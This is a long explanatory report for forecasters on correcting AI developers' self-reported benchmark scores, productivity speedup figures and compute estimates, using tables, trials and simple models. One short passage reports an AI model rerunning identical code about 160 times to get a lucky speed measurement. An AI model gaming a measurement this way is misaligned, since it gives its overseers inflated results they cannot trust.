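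Meta's score for Maverick on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark with correct answers, was roughly accurate. It was only 2.8 points above Epoch's, a difference well within the range of chance. But the score Meta reported at the same launch on a benchmark that rewards style was badly misleading. A forecaster who applied the same discount to both scores would have been wrong about each.

### GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores

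Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 both came from ARC Prize, so a rerun has confirmed the higher score. ARC Prize also published Astra's results at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
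| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Without the Provider Adapter, Astra loses its hidden reasoning between requests and has to redo it from the notes it wrote. That probably explains why effort matters so much in the Standard harness and so little with the adapter. The higher score cost $18,817 to produce and the lower one $26,098, so OpenAI did not get the higher score by spending more.

ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. A forecaster estimating how far Astra is ahead of its rivals should use 62.7%. Someone forecasting what customers could build with it has good reason to use 99.9%, because any programmer can switch on the same features. But other models also gain from better harnesses. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the Standard harness, and The Next Web reports that it cleared every level with one built by Nvidia.

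The 99.9% is also the highest of six Provider Adapter scores. The other five range from 96.7% to 98.6%, and the average of all six is 98.3%. Reporting the highest score instead of the average adds less than 2 percentage points, far smaller than the effect of the harness.

### A launch page that kept changing

OpenAI published Astra's launch post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and reposted it later that afternoon with some numbers changed. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The last column of the table comes from a later copy of OpenAI's page.

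| Figure | First copy | Changed to | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, new ExploitBench set | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
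| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

(A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Forlini found Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score at 83% on the day after the launch, so it changed at least three times.)

OpenAI reversed the changes to the hallucination and FrontierMath figures, which had made Astra look better. It did not reverse the HealthBench changes, which favoured its main rival, Anthropic. Raising Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, because Astra's score was then about three and a half times Sol's instead of about seven times. OpenAI later restored the 5.5% and explained in a footnote that Sol had hit a 300-turn limit that customers using its highest setting would not face, and that it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The published figure for Sol is therefore probably too low, and a forecaster who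 lowered it further because it was self-reported would make it less accurate.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, agreed that all three are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious, pointing out that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly and that higher scores are better for marketing.

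Noise could well explain the FrontierMath changes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Tier 4 has 43 problems, but two are public and normally don't count, so each of the remaining 41 is worth 2.4 points. Fable 5.1's scores of 87.8%, 78% and 83% correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved problems, so the drop of almost 10 points means it solved four fewer problems.

The hallucination rate is harder to judge because OpenAI did not publish the number of test items, as Reuel and Hardy noted. With 200 items, two runs of the same model would differ by as much as 4.2% differs from 2% about one time in five. With 1,000 items, that would happen about one time in 200. But Sol's rate fell and rose at the same times as Astra's. Independent noise would be unlikely to do that, so OpenAI probably changed something about the test or its grading. The change also increased Astra's advantage, taking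 its rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth.

A draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published post listed it as 99.9%. These figures match ARC Prize's scores for maximum and high effort, respectively, in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI seems to have replaced the score for its top setting with the best score at any setting, in line with its footnote.

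None of this changes the overall picture of Astra much, but forecasters collecting scores should save a dated copy of the page and check the live version again a few days later. Technical documents can be more stable, or at least more open about revisions. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the change log of Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the new results.

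The scores a developer reports for rival models need as much care as those for its own. Forlini reports that developers usually copy rivals' scores from published leaderboards, although OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional. *The novelty exposed* (2026) also found copying in technical reports on open models. Of the 40 it examined, 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the competing models under one setup. If a company tests its own model carefully but copies an old score for a rival, the lead it reports can be too large even if its own score is right.

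### How large the gap usually is

Famous disputes are a biased sample, because people rarely write about scores that prove accurate. For a less biased estimate, Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with the score Epoch measured itself.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
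| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But the individual tests could not have detected a modest bias. The threshold for significance was about 4 points for Grok 4 and more than 6 for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The Mistral score also doesn't belong in the comparison, because Mistral had not published one and Epoch used a third party's result that the company endorsed.

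The other seven gaps average +1.1 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1.0, so the true average bias could plausibly be from −0.9 to +3.1. Six of the seven gaps are positive. If developers' scores were as likely to be too low as too high, six or more gaps would be positive about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence of a small upward bias.

The standard error of 1.0 is only a rough estimate. Epoch's errors seem to reflect mostly which 198 questions happen to be in the test. For DeepSeek R1, that alone would give a standard error of 3.2, which is the figure Epoch reports. Developers used the same questions, so this source of error largely cancels out of the gaps, and counting it makes 1.0 too high. But Epoch also treated the developers' scores as exact, which makes 1.0 too low. If each score came from a single run with noise of 2.5 points, that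 noise alone would give the average a standard error of 0.9. The two problems roughly offset each other.

The average gap of 1.1 points is smaller than the gap companies would produce by reporting the better of two such runs, and about 1.7 standard errors below the gap they would produce by reporting the best of five. So picking the best run doesn't seem to be a large problem on this benchmark, at least for the flagship models of 2023 to 2025.

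In *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, got a larger figure from a wider comparison. Donahue compared 194 pairs of developer and independent scores, each pair for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. (The p-value is 0.29 in SPAR's summary of the results and 0.13 in Donahue's project description, both well above the usual threshold of 0.05.) That doesn't prove the two groups are equally accurate, but it gives forecasters no good reason to discount Chinese scores more heavily.

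The gaps vary widely around the average. If the 194 pairs are independent, the width of the confidence interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Many developer-reported scores must be close to the independent ones or below them, while others are 15 or 20 points higher.

Donahue's method has several weaknesses, most of which he describes in *How We Built This*. He used a language model to decide which names in different databases refer to the same model. If it matches a developer's score for a slower, stronger variant with an independent score for a weaker one, the developer appears to have exaggerated. His own audit found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning variants and arbitrary thresholds for removing outliers. He also grades each pair of scores by how well the test conditions match, and gives the lowest grade to pairs whose methods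 explicitly differ, but it is unclear how many of the 194 pairs received that grade.

The methods page also appears to contradict itself. Its example compares two GPQA Diamond scores for the model MiMo-V2-Flash, 83.7% from the developer and 83.5% from Artificial Analysis. Donahue calls this 0.2-point gap "typical of the overall mean", but the mean is 5.0 points. A gap of 0.2 points could still be common, since he reports that the gaps are skewed upwards. For example, if three quarters of all gaps were 0.2 points and the rest were 19.4, the mean would be 5.0.

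Epoch's gap of 1.1 points and Donahue's of 5.0 differ by about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Most likely, the two comparisons measure different things. GPQA Diamond is a short multiple-choice test on which the harness hardly matters, and Donahue's own GPQA example agrees with Epoch's results. His average covers 15 benchmarks and includes the effect of any differences between the developer's test conditions and the outsider's. Matching errors may also account for some of the gap. If this explanation is right, a developer's score is usually accurate to within a point or two for the conditions the company used, and most of Donahue's 5 points come from outsiders using other conditions. Neither comparison can detect training on test material, which would raise both the developer's score and the outsider's.

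### Discounting a score

Most of the gap comes from test conditions, so a forecaster should correct for those first. This requires finding the model version, harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts behind the company's score, then looking for an independent score under the conditions that matter for the forecast. If one exists, the forecaster can use it instead of guessing at most of the correction.

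If a new model has no score from a common harness, a forecaster can estimate one using the developer's earlier models. Suppose a company reports 80% on a coding benchmark with its own harness, and two of its earlier models scored 6 and 10 points higher in the company's harness than in the common one. Subtracting the average difference of 8 points gives 72%. This estimate is rough because the new model may depend on its harness much more than the older ones did.

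The second correction is for the gap that remains on that particular benchmark when the conditions match. For GPQA Diamond, it is about 1 point. If it has been about 2 points for the coding benchmark, the estimate drops to 70%. Subtracting Donahue's 5 points here would count differences between harnesses twice, because his figure already includes them. His figure is more suitable when the company doesn't disclose its test conditions at all.

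Often a benchmark has only a few past comparisons, and their average may be misleading. A forecaster can then combine it with the average across all benchmarks:

expected gap = overall average + v/(v + s²/n) × (benchmark's average − overall average)

Here n is the number of comparisons on the benchmark, s is the standard deviation of single gaps within it, and v is the variance of the true average gap across benchmarks. Suppose the overall average gap is 5, and three comparisons on one benchmark average 12. If s is 8 and v is 16, the fraction is 0.43 and the expected gap is 8. With 30 comparisons averaging 12, the expected gap would be 11.2.

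The last step is to widen the uncertainty. In the coding example, the harness conversion might be off by 4 points, the remaining gap by 3 and the run by 2.5. If these errors are independent, their squares add up to 31.25, which gives a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The forecaster can then weigh 70%, give or take 5.6, against their own prior estimate, with the bias-and-noise formula described earlier. If the company keeps its conditions secret, the standard deviation should be closer to the 11 points implied by Donahue's pairs. The range should also extend further down than up, because very large gaps are usually in the developer's favour. (Independent scores have errors of their own. In June 2026, for example, Epoch had to correct errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.)

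Taking a flat percentage off every score gives the wrong correction in almost every case described here, though it would be simpler. A 6% cut would have lowered o3's 25% on FrontierMath to 23.5%, but Epoch measured about 10% for the released model. The same cut would have lowered GPT-5's 85.7% on GPQA Diamond to 80.6%, but Epoch measured 84.5%.

A flat cut also treats strong and weak models inconsistently. Taking 6% off a score of 98% gives 92% and nearly quadruples the model's error rate, while taking 6% off a score of 40% raises the error rate only from 60% to 62.4%. Where a lower number is better, as with Astra's hallucination rate, the cut makes the model look better than the company claimed, because 4.2% becomes 3.9%.

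## Company figures on how much AI speeds up their own work

Companies' figures on how much AI speeds up their own work are harder to correct than benchmark scores, because nobody can rerun three months of Anthropic's research without AI to see how much longer it would have taken. They also matter more to anyone forecasting when AI will take over AI research.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 run from below 2x to 52x, mainly because they count different things.

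| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2x | April 2026 | Anthropic's estimate of how much AI multiplies the overall pace of its progress |
| About 4x | March 2026 | Research staff's estimates of how much more they produce with AI than without it |
| 8x | Second quarter of 2026 | Merged lines of code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 |
| 52x | April 2026 | How much faster Claude made some code for training a small model |
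| Over 80% | May 2026 | Claude's share of merged lines |
| 26% | August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision |

The estimate of below 2x comes from Anthropic's April system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The 26% comes from a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, and the rest come from Anthropic's June post on AI that builds itself. The 52x is the easiest to misread. It comes from a test in which Anthropic gives each new model the same training code and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled person could make the code run 4x faster in four to eight hours. Anthropic warns that the result is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

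### Counting lines of code

Companies often quote the share of their code that AI writes, the same measure Amodei used in his 90% prediction. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

The same share of AI-written code can go with very different amounts of total code. If engineers write as many lines as before and AI adds the rest, total output is 1/(1 − share) times what it was, so a 25% share means 1.33 times as many lines and an 80% share means five times as many. But if AI only writes lines that engineers would otherwise have written, even an 80% share means no extra code, and the benefit is whatever engineers do with the time they save.

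Lines merged per contributor is a better measure because it counts total output. At Anthropic it was flat from 2021 to 2024, then started to climb in 2025 when Claude began running code itself. If Anthropic's output is 8 times the old level and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times what engineers used to write by hand. That is hard to reconcile with an Anthropic employee's statement in the June post that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Much of that 20% is probably Claude's work that Anthropic failed to track, or code that other software generated.

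The June post attributes the 8x to "the typical engineer". But METR researcher Thomas Kwa, who analysed the figure in July 2026, notes that it is total code divided by the number of people who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If nine out of ten engineers produced 3 times as much as before and the tenth produced 53 times as much, the average would be 8x, although the typical engineer would be at 3x.

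Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published the figure while preparing to go public, so the caveat runs somewhat against the company's interest, but it gives no estimate of how large the overstatement is.

### Figures that Claude graded

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads, and the rated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If the rating model or its instructions changed between those months, the ratings could have risen without any change in the work.

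Another Anthropic test shows how much such grades can depend on which cases the company picks. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course and the researcher's next move left room for improvement. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic disclosed both results, the second in a footnote.

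Even if accurate, the 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, not a speedup. If that 26% took no human time and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the company would get through 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as much work. The true gain would be smaller if people spent time supervising Claude, or if Claude led projects that nobody would otherwise have started. It would be larger if Claude also helped with the work that people lead.

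### What employees think

The 4x comes from a poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. They estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The June post gives a median of around 4x, and the system card gives a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". (A geometric mean averages multipliers by their ratios, so 2x and 8x average to 4x, not 5x.) Answers varied widely, but a few extreme ones probably didn't produce the 4x, because they would have pulled the geometric mean away from the median.

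Employees may not be able to judge this accurately. In June Anthropic said it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about what the question meant. It had a similar concern about a smaller survey in the same system card, in which one of 18 participants thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that this number would fall if it discussed the question with them, as had happened with its previous model. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

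Ryan Greenblatt's response to the 4x, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, lists several things that "4x" could mean:

- AI is as useful as having everyone at the company work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, but without AI. Greenblatt calls this *serial labor acceleration*.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees with similar skills, but without AI.
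- The work that people did last week would have taken them four times as long without AI.

The last is the easiest to achieve, because people who have AI choose tasks it does quickly. Having four times as many employees also speeds up research much less than having everyone work four times as fast, since one step often has to finish before the next can start.

Greenblatt guessed in April that serial labor acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x, and he thought well-informed employees there would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. The 4x figure depends on how 130 people interpreted one question. If he came to believe it, he would shorten his median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

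### Testing people's estimates

METR has measured how well developers judge their own speedup from AI. In its first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

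Adjusting Anthropic's poll for that error gives different answers depending on the method. The developers believed a task took 0.8 times as long with AI when it really took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.8, or about 1.5. Dividing 4x by 1.5 gives 2.7x. Alternatively, someone who reports 4x believes that tasks take 25% as long with AI, and adding the developers' error of 39 percentage points makes that 64%, a speedup of only 1.6x. The second answer is very close to Greenblatt's guess, but the trial gives no reason to prefer it. The error may also be different for Anthropic's staff, because the developers in the trial were using much weaker AI and many of them had little experience with it.

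In August 2025, METR began trying to update the result with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect (38% less to 9% more for the returning developers, and 15% less to 9% more for the new ones).

METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part at all. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which can't have helped.)

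A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. But if the developer holds back the two tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, although developers in the first trial believed AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

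### Speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to improve on polls like Anthropic's by asking about speed and value separately. When asked how much longer their work would have taken without AI, respondents gave a median answer of 3x. On three questions about how much more their work was worth because of AI, the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

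The gap makes sense because people use AI to do things that weren't worth doing before. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Measured by speed, that is four years of work in a few weeks at most. But without Claude, Anthropic would be very unlikely to have assigned someone to the problem for four years, so the gain was a drop in errors rather than four years of an engineer's normal output.

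Anthropic's poll specified projects that people would have been working on even without AI, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think about the tasks they do now that they have it. If 3x in speed corresponds to 1.4x to 2x in value, a reported 4x could easily mean about 2x in value.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents who had put their gain at 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. They may judge more accurately because of the trial, as METR weakly believes, or they may have overreacted to it.

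The sample is also far from random. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and academics and doctoral students made up 37% of respondents. Applying these results to Anthropic requires assuming that its engineers, who probably use AI far more than the respondents do, misjudge its effects in much the same way.

### From 8x code to research output

Kwa avoids opinions altogether and starts from the 8x. Since coding is only part of a researcher's job, he uses a standard economic formula for output that depends on two inputs, known as the Cobb-Douglas function:

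research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. (In this model, people who divide their time as productively as possible spend exactly that share of it on coding, so the time share reveals the exponent.) Kwa sets β at 50%, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. If code rises 8 times and everything else stays the same, research output rises by 8^0.5 = 2.83 times. He calls this *researcher uplift*, and it is the same idea as Greenblatt's serial labor acceleration.

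The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If code and other work are like left and right shoes, extra code is of little use on its own. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is 0 for left and right shoes, 1 in the formula and higher for close substitutes. Kwa worked out what each value of σ would imply, given that code output has risen eightfold.

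| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

When σ is low, researchers spend less time coding because they need more of everything else. They could still produce 8 times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding enormously productive, and the time this frees up makes them almost as productive overall as in the Cobb-Douglas case. When σ is high, they spend more time coding, so a modest speedup per hour is enough. The overall uplift therefore hardly depends on σ. At σ = 0, however, an 8x rise would be impossible, because code could rise only as much as other work, which could at most double, from half of people's time to all of it.

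This stability is partly luck, because Kwa shows that the estimate is least sensitive to σ when code output has risen by e², or about 7.4 times, which is close to 8. The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which he holds fixed for simplicity. The uplift is 8^0.3 = 1.87x if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.29x if they spent 70%. It reaches 2x only if coding took up at least a third of their time.

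### How much of the code is worth having

Kwa's larger worry is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024, because AI tends to write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the 8x by the central estimate of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of 4.4^0.5, or about 2.1x.

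He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per contributor at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones before them.

AI also speeds up writing some kinds of code more than others. In another version of the model, Kwa assumes that if AI makes low-stakes code 27 times faster to write, it makes high-stakes code only 3 times faster (the cube root). Much of the extra code is then low-stakes, and the estimated uplift is between 2.33x and 2.66x. Adding the correction for wordiness lowers it to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

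Some of the code may be barely useful. Kwa describes colleagues at METR using AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. AI can also generate pointless work on its own. Anthropic's system card describes a session in which Mythos Preview, after speeding up some code, ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement.

After weighing these problems, Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5x. His METR colleague Nate Rush thinks this puts too much weight on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. By Kwa's formula, that would be an uplift of about 1.6x. But Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If it made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, his 2.83x would become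 3.2x.

About 2x to 2.5x seems a reasonable reading of the 8x figure, though 1.6x and 3.2x are both quite possible. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before AI and how they divide it now. Kwa's mathematics could also use another check, since he says Claude checked it but no other person did.

### Faster researchers and the pace of progress

Anthropic said in the system card that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the overall pace of the company's progress. This can be consistent with both Kwa's estimate and the staff poll, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and the number of experiments depends on computing power. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown.

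Greenblatt's rough formula for this is

research speed = researcher uplift^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Both quantities are relative to their values without AI. AI doesn't increase computing power, so that stays at 1, and Kwa's 2.83x becomes 2.83^0.55 = 1.77x. Greenblatt adds another step because he thinks only about two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The pace of overall progress is then two thirds of the research speed plus one third.

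| Researcher uplift | Research speed | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27x | 1.18x |
| 2.5x (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66x | 1.44x |
| 2.83x (from 8x code) | 1.77x | 1.51x |
| 4x (Anthropic's poll) | 2.14x | 1.76x |
| 5.3x | 2.50x | 2.00x |

Even the full 4x uplift would not double overall progress, which would take 5.3x. Kwa compares Anthropic's statement with research speed, which doubles at an uplift of about 3.5x, but the statement was about overall progress. The exponent is a guess, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.7, an uplift of 2.83x would slightly more than double research speed, but overall progress would be only 1.7 times as fast.

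Anthropic's own conversion is more conservative still. It estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, that power is ln 2/ln 40 = 0.19, and the 4x in the poll makes progress only 4^0.19, or 1.3, times as fast. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this estimate, and by his formula 40x would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic hasn't published its model, so outsiders can't tell which of its assumptions produce the difference.

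Anthropic had other reasons for ruling out a doubling. Its index of its models' capabilities had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the change in trend. But it attributed this to specific advances by human researchers, whom it interviewed to confirm that AI hadn't helped much. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, although it gave external reviewers more detail.

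Anthropic also followed up early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These checks are better evidence than the poll because Anthropic looked at what had happened instead of asking for a speedup multiplier.

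A low figure in a safety document deserves some suspicion too. Anthropic used a doubling as its threshold for dangerous acceleration, so it had a reason to find a speedup below 2x, even though it also had a reason to advertise 8x that same spring. It argued, among other things, that any acceleration up to that point came from older models and so didn't implicate Mythos Preview. Greenblatt replies that this is backwards, because if weaker models had caused a large speedup, a stronger model should cause a larger one. In its review of the February report, which covered only earlier models, METR had also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it can fully automate it.

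Anthropic said it held its April conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model, and its wording has changed since. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, it placed the model well below its human engineers at AI research and development and still described progress as on trend. By August, it said in its risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the autumn, it estimated that its progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.5x speedup corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.8x, almost exactly what Kwa derived from the 8x figure. That agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rely on Anthropic's data and guessed exponents.

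METR's November study found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. This can be consistent with AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.5, because more computing power and better human ideas also speed it up.

### Using the trend instead of the level

If nobody knows whether uplift is 1.6x or 4x, a forecaster might do better to estimate how fast it is growing. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tracks uplift minus 1, the part of a worker's output that AI adds. It says employee surveys at Anthropic found a coding uplift of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. The added part therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. After adjusting for Mythos Preview being well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, the group gets a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

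Employees probably exaggerate, but that may not affect the doubling time. Suppose they always overstate the added part by the same factor, c:

reported uplift − 1 = c × (true uplift − 1)

If c is 3, a true uplift of 1.1x, then 1.2x, then 1.4x will appear in surveys as 1.3x, 1.6x and 2.2x. The part above 1x doubles at each step in both series, so the surveys give the right doubling time even though all their figures are too high.

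The current level of uplift affects the forecast date, but not by much. The group's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts coding uplift at 2x now and assumes that it will be about 20x when AI can fully automate coding. The added part (uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. If uplift is only 1.5x today, the added part starts at 0.5 and needs one more doubling. Each doubling takes 3.6 months, so halving the estimate of what AI adds today delays the forecast by less than four months.

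All of this depends on c staying the same, and the group acknowledges that a growing bias would spoil the argument. If c itself doubles every year, part of the reported growth is just growing exaggeration. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 12/3.6 = 3.33 doublings a year. Taking away the one that comes from the bias leaves 2.33, so the true doubling time is 12/2.33, or about 5.1 months. The 4.2 doublings would then take 22 months instead of 15. (Kokotajlo uses five months himself, partly in deference to colleagues who think that uplift is growing more slowly.)

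The bias may well grow as AI gets better, because people use AI for more tasks that they wouldn't have done by hand, which widens the gap between speed and value. Engineers who haven't written code for months also get worse at estimating how long it would take without AI. But the bias could shrink if employees learn about results like METR's. To explain the entire rise in Anthropic's surveys, the bias would have had to grow twelvefold in seven months, which is hard to believe.

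The bias may not be a constant factor c on the added part of the uplift. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had increased their output when it had reduced it, and multiplying a loss by a positive c cannot produce a gain. If people instead overstate their whole uplift by a fixed ratio, the surveys understate its growth. With a ratio of 1.2, reported uplifts of 1.25x and 4x would mean true uplifts of 1.04x and 3.3x, and the added part would have grown 56-fold rather than twelvefold.

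The surveys behind the trend are also small. METR notes that the ones in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, compared with 130 for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's code figures provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Kwa's formula converts increases in code output of 2.5x, 5.8x and 8x in three successive quarters into uplifts of 1.58x, 2.41x and 2.83x. The uplift above 1x grew from 0.58 to 1.83 over those six months, a doubling time of 3.6 months, which matches the group's figure from the surveys. But most of the growth came between the first two quarters, and the doubling time between the last two was about eight months. The last quarter's figure may be too low, since Kwa thinks it covers only about the first half of a quarter in which output was still rising. If AI code became wordier or less useful over the period, the code figures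 also have a growing bias.

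## Compute, spending and revenue figures

AI companies' figures on computing power, spending and revenue are easier to check than their productivity figures. Chips need buildings and cooling that outsiders can see from above, and a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish accounts. But these figures are less direct evidence of AI progress, because even if they were exact, a forecaster would still have to work out what the companies' models can do.

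### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it takes to train a model. Forecasters track it because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills gaps in its database of AI models, describes two main methods for estimating training compute when a company hasn't published it.

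One method counts the operations that the training required:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. If the model goes through the same text twice, the tokens count twice.

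The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could do per second, and utilization is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Epoch puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30% to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because utilization is usually a guess.

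If a company discloses enough for both methods, an outsider can set the two results equal and solve for utilization. A utilization of 5% or 120% would show that at least one of the company's figures is wrong or doesn't mean what it seems to mean.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3

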